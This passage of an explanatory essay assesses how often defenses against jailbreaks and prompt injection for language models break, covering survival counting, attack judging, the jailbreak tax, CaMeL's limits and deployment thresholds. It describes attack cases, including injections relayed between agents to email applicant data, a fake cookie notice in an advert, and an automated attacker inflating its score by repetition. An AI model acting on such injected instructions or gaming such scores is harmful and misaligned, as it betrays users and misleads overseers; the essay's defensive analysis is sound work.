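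Some studies also report many tests of a few defenses. For example, the 72 fine-tuning runs by Zloczower and colleagues covered six defenses. Treating every run as an independent failure would raise the lower bound on the break rate to 96%. Counting each defense once would give a lower bound of only 61% even if all six failed, and it isn't clear that they did.

### How long defenses last

Nasr and colleagues posted their re-test in October 2025. They cite a March 2024 paper for Spotlighting, an October 2024 guide for Prompt Sandwiching and a July 2025 paper for Meta SecAlign, so these defenses were about 19, 12 and 3 months old. The team tested all the defenses at about the same time, so these ages don't measure how durable each one was. A re-test can also come after a defense's first break, as it did for the Protect AI detector, which Zhan and colleagues had broken earlier that year.

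Defenses that nobody has broken yet are harder to count. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the break had not happened when observation stopped but could still happen later. Dropping these defenses from the count overstates how often defenses are broken, while treating them as permanently safe understates it.

In a hypothetical set of ten defenses, two break after 6 months and one after 12. Four are unbroken but only 9 months old, and three are unbroken after 18 months. An analyst who looked only at the broken defenses would report an average life of 8 months, and one who treated all the others as safe would report a break rate of 30%.

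The usual method for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each defense for as long as someone has observed it:

- At 6 months, 8 of 10 defenses survive, which is 80%.
- By 12 months, the four newer defenses have dropped out of the calculation. Three of the remaining four survive, which is 75%.
- The estimated share that lasts beyond a year is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so 40% break within a year.

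This method assumes that the defenses that dropped out were as likely to break as the ones that remained. It also estimates the time until somebody publishes a break, rather than how long the defense is secure. Researchers in a medical study check whether every patient is alive, but nobody checks most defenses, so one that no capable attacker has examined can stay "unbroken" indefinitely. A careful count would therefore record the serious attempts to break each defense as well as the months it survived, although attackers rarely publish their failures.

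### How far the medical analogy goes

Attackers adapt to new defenses, unlike blood clots, which don't adapt to stockings. A defense that passed a fair test in 2024 may therefore fail one in 2026, even if the first test was right. Antibiotics are a closer medical comparison, because bacteria evolve resistance to them. Doctors still run trials of antibiotics, but they don't assume that old results hold forever. Reaffirmations of language model defenses should carry a date for the same reason, and they probably become outdated much sooner.

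Defenses also change. On September 23, 2025, Google Cloud announced that an upgraded version of Model Armor's injection and jailbreak filter was available in the EU. The re-test appeared the following month, so its results may describe a filter that some customers no longer had. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update closed models without announcing it, which makes it hard to repeat a test or compare two defenses.

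Surgeons also improve their techniques, and supporters of a reversed operation sometimes say that the trial tested an outdated version. Prasad and Ioannidis's rule for reviving a practice would work for language model defenses too, so that a patched defense still counts as reversed until it passes a test at least as demanding as the one it failed. Without such a rule, a company could dismiss any bad result by releasing an update.

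A more practical obstacle is that few re-tests compare attacks with the defense on and off, which is necessary to identify a reversal. For example, Zhan and colleagues and Li and colleagues found breaks without making this comparison, so a coder would have to mark their results inconclusive for reversal. Future teams could add it with little extra work by running their best attack once more with the defense off, adapting the attack to the undefended model if necessary.

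Averages also mean something different in security than in medicine. A drug that saves an extra 15 patients in every 100 helps those 15 whatever happens to the others. But when a filter stops an extra 15 injections in every 100, an attacker who can try repeatedly may use one of the others. The medical method measures average benefit, so a reaffirmation doesn't show that a defense will stop a determined attacker. Average benefit is still the right measure for an operator deciding whether to keep a filter that mostly faces careless attacks.

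Despite these differences, the core of the method carries over, because it requires only that people adopted a practice and that somebody later compared it fairly with a lesser alternative. The reasons for failure also look similar. A low success rate for old attacks is a surrogate outcome, like the reduction in extra heartbeats that cardiologists achieved without saving lives. Developers also generalize from one model to another, as doctors did from surgical patients to stroke patients. Evertz and colleagues found unsupported generalization of this kind in 34 of the 72 papers they examined.

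### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every code depends on somebody deciding which attacks worked. This is easiest for prompt injection, because a program can check whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted. But the automatic check sometimes made mistakes in the competition Nasr and colleagues ran, so they needed people to settle appeals.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues note that even non-experts reading an answer often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers therefore usually ask another language model to judge, which causes three problems:

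- Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. This makes attacks look better than they are.
- An attack that fools the defended model may also fool the judge, so that a real success looks like a failure, or the reverse.
- A defense may use a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case, a defense that runs the judge itself and blocks whatever it flags will get a perfect score, including on answers that the judge wrongly considers safe.

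The last problem is the most serious for counting reversals because it affects only the defended side of the comparison. To address it, the coders could require a judge unrelated to the defense and a hand-checked sample from both sides.

Automated attackers can exploit a flawed score too. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score gave no information about StruQ. The team checked reported successes by hand partly to catch such cases.

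#### Beyond the success rate

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. They argue for also measuring the resources attacks require and their consistency. In their own tests on a Llama model, the most efficient attack used about 900 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per harmful request and the least efficient about 444,000. A defense that forces attackers to switch from the first to the second has some value, even if both attacks eventually succeed.

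Scoring a defense by the relative reduction in attack success, as Luo and Han did, gives the kind of comparison needed to identify a reversal, but the result depends heavily on the attack. On the same Llama model, the guard classifier LlamaGuard scored 100% against two attacks and 0% against two others. Coders should name the main attack beforehand, as medical researchers name a primary outcome, because choosing it afterward would let them get almost any result they wanted.

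#### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak may succeed and still produce a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless math and biology questions, which have known answers, and then jailbreaking the models. The tax is (B − J)/B, where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the answers the jailbreak obtained. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, for example, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced accuracy in math by up to 92%.

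The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, has shrunk as models have improved, which weakens the case that many breaks matter less than they seem to. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using mostly biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers that weaker models often failed to decode, while stronger models could decode them and still answer the question.

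The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

Their figures probably overstate how well jailbroken models perform. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a careful attacker would, but they chose it using the same questions they scored it on. The questions were also multiple choice. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agent task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training. A count of reversals should therefore record how useful the answers were separately from whether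 the attack succeeded, and should not assume that a loss measured on one model or task applies to another.

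## How much evidence to require before deployment

Companies have to decide whether to rely on a defense long before anyone can count how often defenses like it fail. They can require serious attempts to break it first, deploy it and fix problems as they appear, or design the product so that a successful attack on the model can't do much damage. There are good arguments for all three policies, though their supporters are often thinking of different attackers.

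### Testing before claiming

Nasr and colleagues want developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses, and to claim robustness only if those attempts fail. They report that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They also suggest that academic developers spend some time attacking a new defense by hand, since they know it best, and release it in a form that others can easily attack.

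*Claudini* proposes using an attack designed by AI agents as a minimum test. This makes the evidence required before deployment easier to produce, because a small team no longer has to find a specialist. However, the test requires the model's weights, so only the developer could run it on a closed model.

Prasad and Cifu made a similar demand of medicine in their 2011 article *Medical Reversal: Why We Must Raise the Bar Before Adopting New Technologies*. Early testing matters partly because people are slow to give up a practice they have adopted, as the return of routine stenting showed. A company may be just as slow to drop a filter once it has built a product around the filter and told customers it works. Early testing also takes much less time and effort for language models than for drugs. A clinical trial can take years and thousands of patients, while the search attack by Nasr and colleagues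 often succeeded within a few dozen queries.

The value of passing such a test depends on how strong the attacker was, as the swarm attacks on Gemini 4 Argon showed, so developers have to repeat the test as attackers improve.

Requiring every defense to pass an adaptive test before deployment would keep some useful defenses out of products. Model Armor, for example, would have failed, although it made attacks succeed less often. The adaptive test makes more sense as a condition for calling a defense robust than for deploying it.

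### Deploying imperfect defenses and improving them

If a company is going to launch a chatbot anyway, holding back an imperfect filter protects nobody, and even a broken filter can stop unskilled attackers. A company can also combine several imperfect defenses. Anthropic uses its classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the conversation, so if an attacker gets past one, another may still catch them.

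Deployment also gives developers information they can't get in a laboratory, because real users try things that testers don't think of. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays people to report jailbreaks and buys others on the black market. It retrains its model and classifiers on these jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is faster than a drug company can improve a pill.

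Haslam and colleagues describe the same trade-off in cancer care. Patients who receive a treatment early gain from not waiting if a trial later confirms that it works, but if the trial refutes it, they have borne the side effects and expense and may have missed something better. Similarly, an operator whose defense later fails has borne false refusals and computing costs, and may have missed a better defense it might have bought instead.

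The argument for early deployment is weaker if the product would not launch without the defense. The choice is then between launching with an imperfect filter and not launching at all, so it is not enough for the filter to block a few more attacks than having no filter would. For example, Anthropic could offer the public Claude Fable 5, a model with dangerous cyber abilities, only because of its safeguards.

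Layering defenses also helps less against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, and McKenzie and colleagues beat a layered pipeline by attacking one component at a time.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A third approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to restrict what happens next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a defense against prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

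1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short computer program that sets out the whole task.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date from an email. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the operator's security policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

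Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain a planted instruction to send them to a stranger too. The privileged model has already written the program and never receives the notes, so the instruction can't add a second email.

#### The cost in usefulness

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL originally solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for a strong guarantee, but CaMeL also makes the agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as no defense on the median AgentDojo task.

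AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well, however, because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require a change of plan partway through. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require one, such as a purchase in which the agent discovers at checkout that it has to log in. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the four models in their main comparison, but the agents completed no tasks either. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53%.

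The AgentDyn team considers Meta SecAlign a more practical choice because it completed 55% of the tasks and let through 9% of the attacks. But the team used a standard attack without adapting it to each defense, and Meta SecAlign had already failed against an adaptive attack. The AgentDyn results are therefore good evidence about usefulness but much weaker evidence about security.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a loss between these extremes. On a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce the loss, since they write better programs, but the loss is still substantial.

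The choice of security policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of policies on AgentDojo. Both held attack success below 1%, but the agent completed 33% of its tasks under one set and 63% under the other. With only the benchmark's built-in defense, it completed 84%, and attacks succeeded 14% of the time. An operator who gives up after trying one strict policy may therefore be rejecting a design that would work better with a different policy.

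#### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents handled an instruction planted in the database as data. But the second agent included it in its message to the third, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their repair keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels when agents communicate. It stopped all the attacks in their benchmark, though those attacks were fixed in advance and rarely worked on the newest models anyway.

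Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in outside text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL without its policy checks on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and an injection succeeded. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful.

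An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model has to plan in advance for many situations, such as a cookie notice that the agent must close. When the team put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The adapted agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, helped report these limits as a co-author of both this paper and the one on multiple agents.

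Simpler restrictions have similar gaps. Singh and Srinivasa tested an agent that could upload reports only to an approved service. Planted instructions got it to include a secret in the upload, and the rule allowed this because it checked only the destination. Cutting off the agent's network access prevented the harm, but the agent then completed only 12 of 24 runs in one set of harmless tasks. In a further test of four runs, a narrower rule about what the upload could contain blocked both attacks and allowed both harmless uploads. That is too few runs to show that the rule would hold up, but the results suggest that careful restrictions can interfere less with harmless work than blunt ones.

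None of this helps much against jailbreaks. CaMeL trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### Weighing attacks by the harm they do

The case for an imperfect filter depends on who attacks and how much damage they do. In an invented example, an operator faces 1,000 attacks. Casual users make 950, and the filter blocks 90% of these. Skilled attackers who adapt to the filter make the other 50, and it blocks 5% of those. A successful casual attack does one unit of harm, and a successful adaptive attack does 100.

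| | Casual | Adaptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Attacks blocked | 855 | 2.5 | 857.5 (86%) |
| Harm with no filter | 950 | 5,000 | 5,950 |
| Harm averted | 855 | 250 | 1,105 (19%) |

The filter stops 86% of attacks but averts only 19% of the harm. Blocking every casual attack would avert only another 95 units of harm, while raising the block rate for adaptive attacks from 5% to 7% would avert another 100.

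The result depends heavily on how much more harm adaptive attacks do than casual ones. If they did only 10 times as much, the same filter would avert 61% of the harm. With no adaptive attackers, it would avert 90%. A shop's customer service bot may have almost no adaptive attackers, and a model that can help people make weapons is probably closer to the first case.

An operator also has to count what the filter costs:

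Net benefit = harm averted − cost of false refusals − harm added by false reassurance

Suppose the operator also gets 100,000 legitimate requests, the filter wrongly refuses 1% of them, and each refusal does half a unit of harm. The refusals then do 500 units of harm, which leaves a net benefit of 605. Now suppose the operator sees the 86% figure and stops checking the agent's payments by hand. The attacks that get past the filter did 4,845 units of harm with the checks in place. If dropping the checks raises that harm by 12.5%, the increase cancels the net benefit.

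False refusals can do more harm during an attack, because an attacker who can't take over an agent can still stop it from completing many of its tasks. Prompt Guard 2, one of the filters in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn tests, discards a whole document if it detects an injection, including any information the agent needs. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks without an attack and 21% under attack.

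#### Estimating the harm

The numbers in the example would be hard to measure. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate them for a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Their method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this definition, following the UK Ministry of Defence.

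The hypothetical developer has testers try to get the model to fulfill a set of harmful requests, and records how many requests each tester gets fulfilled over time. It adds time for account bans, which it measures separately. Experts then estimate how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of work. The developer combines these estimates to calculate the expected harm with and without the model. It releases the model only if the difference is below a limit it set in advance, and it keeps testing after release.

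This clearly improves on reporting an attack success rate, because it connects the test to the deployment decision. But the example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend and assumes the model adds no other risk of the same kind. In the invented filter example, skilled attackers accounted for most of the harm. The safety case also assumes the developer can fix a growing problem within a month, a figure Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in.

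GovAI, an AI governance research organization, argued in its comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that deployment should not depend on comparing estimated risk with a numerical limit. It preferred a broader set of thresholds, including ones based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. That seems sensible while the estimates rest so heavily on expert opinion. The calculation is still useful for showing which assumption matters most.

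### Accelerated approval in medicine

Medicine has a compromise between waiting for proof and adopting a treatment on weak evidence. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

By the end of 2021, half of the FDA's accelerated approvals (139) had become regular approvals, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Another 12% (32) had been withdrawn, and the rest were still unresolved. The median time to regular approval was 3.2 years, while the median time to withdrawal was about ten years for drugs approved before 2012. The analysis also gives a median of 2.3 years for conversions in the latest decade, but that figure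 leaves out drugs still awaiting confirmation, so it understates how long conversion takes.

Failure was more common among cancer drugs. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15 of the 66 cancer uses approved this way since 2009 (23%) were withdrawn because the drug was no better than standard care.

Even when later trials confirm an early approval, they may not show that the drug lengthens life. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. They estimate that 80% received a drug for a use that later won regular approval, but only 45% received one that trials showed to lengthen life, partly because many confirmatory trials measured a surrogate outcome again. A developer who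 follows up one static test of a defense with another makes the same mistake.

Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still added about 76,000 years of life, at a cost to Medicare of about $263,000 per year gained. Three of the 90 approvals produced more than two-thirds of the benefit. A policy of early adoption can therefore be worthwhile overall if a few of the things adopted help a great deal, even if most do little.

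*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals that became regular ones, found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. Late trials are common. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline.

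A company could approve a defense provisionally, much as regulators approve some drugs before their benefit is confirmed. The approval would name an adaptive test and set a deadline for running it. The deadline could be weeks away instead of years, because the test doesn't depend on tracking patients' survival. The approval should expire automatically if the test isn't run in time, since drugs without confirmed benefit have stayed on the market until somebody removed them.

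If a filter proves weak, it would usually be better to keep it and withdraw whatever the company allowed because of it. Removing the filter may let more attacks through, whereas taking away a useless drug spares patients its side effects. The company might instead stop an agent from making payments, for example, until its defense passes testing.

### A threshold that rises with the stakes

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Each row in the table below adds to the requirements of the row above.

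| Possible harm | Example | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | A chatbot that suggests recipes | A static test with the defense on and off |
| Moderate | An assistant that drafts emails for the user to approve | An adaptive test by the developers |
| Serious and hard to undo | An agent that makes payments | An attack by independent testers who know the design and have a stated budget, then monitoring with a withdrawal rule |
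| Catastrophic | A model that could help someone make a biological weapon | A public bounty before and after release |

A withdrawal rule must specify in advance what triggers it and what happens next. A company might, for example, promise to switch off an agent's payments within a day if an outside tester can redirect them in more than 5% of scenarios. Without such a rule, the people who decide whether a failure is serious will be people who lose money if they admit that it is.

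Monitoring helps little once a company has published a model's weights, so the evidence for an open-weight model's defenses has to come before release, and independent testers should be free to fine-tune the model. System designs such as CaMeL can reduce the evidence required for an agent, since a prompt injection that can't trigger a payment does less harm. But testers then need to attack the system's restrictions as well as the model.

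#### Which steps have evidence behind them

The case against relying on static tests alone is very strong, because defenses that passed them have repeatedly failed adaptive tests. There is also good evidence that developers should not be the only ones running adaptive tests, because outsiders broke JBShield and a series of image defenses after the developers had run their own adaptive tests.

Independent attackers clearly find failures that developers miss, but nobody has shown that defenses that survive an independent attack last longer than others. Finding out would require tracking the surviving defenses for a year or two.

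The evidence for bounties is mixed. Anthropic's bounty showed that its classifiers were hard for most people to beat, but did not rule out a better attack, such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support public programs for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that a company needs sound basic security first.

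The withdrawal rule rests mostly on judgment and on the comparison with drugs, where slow withdrawals left patients on treatments that didn't work. The boundaries between the rows and the size of the attackers' budget are also matters of judgment. A reasonable starting point is to give testers at least as much time and money as a real attacker would spend, but for the worst harms nobody knows how much that is.

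### What developers have to do now

As of early December 2026, most requirements are voluntary or let the developer decide how much evidence is enough. Leading companies have written safety frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous and commit them to specific safeguards for a model that has those abilities. Anthropic, for example, applied its "ASL-3" safeguards to a new model in May 2025 under its framework. But companies usually judge for themselves whether a model has these abilities and whether their safeguards are good enough.

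The UK AI Security Institute has published guidance on making that judgment. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they have in mind
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather evidence that these work, with third parties either collecting or assessing it
4. plan regular reassessments
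5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why

The first step requires developers to write down the claim and the threat model, which would settle many arguments about whether a defense has broken. The last step does not set a passing threshold. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that linking test results to decisions is a key challenge, and it offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer.

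FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is more concrete, since a model either withstands the listed attacks or doesn't. A company can hardly call it unrealistic, because FAR.AI built it from defenses that competitors already use. But it is a static test, so it belongs in the first row of the table, and companies can ignore it unless governments or large customers require it.

The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement. Its AI Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice, published in 2025, to help show compliance. Signatories commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and normally to outside evaluation. The code doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum budget for the attackers.

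Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of their models. Each company must also form an internal team to do the same. The companies made these commitments in an accord they signed with President Trump in September, and there is no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

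*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards for safety controls are not due until January, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. If the standards let auditors attack the safeguards with full knowledge of the design and a realistic budget, the accord could provide the independent test that most deployed safeguards lack. If auditors only review the companies' own test results, they may approve the same kind of evidence that has so often proved unreliable.
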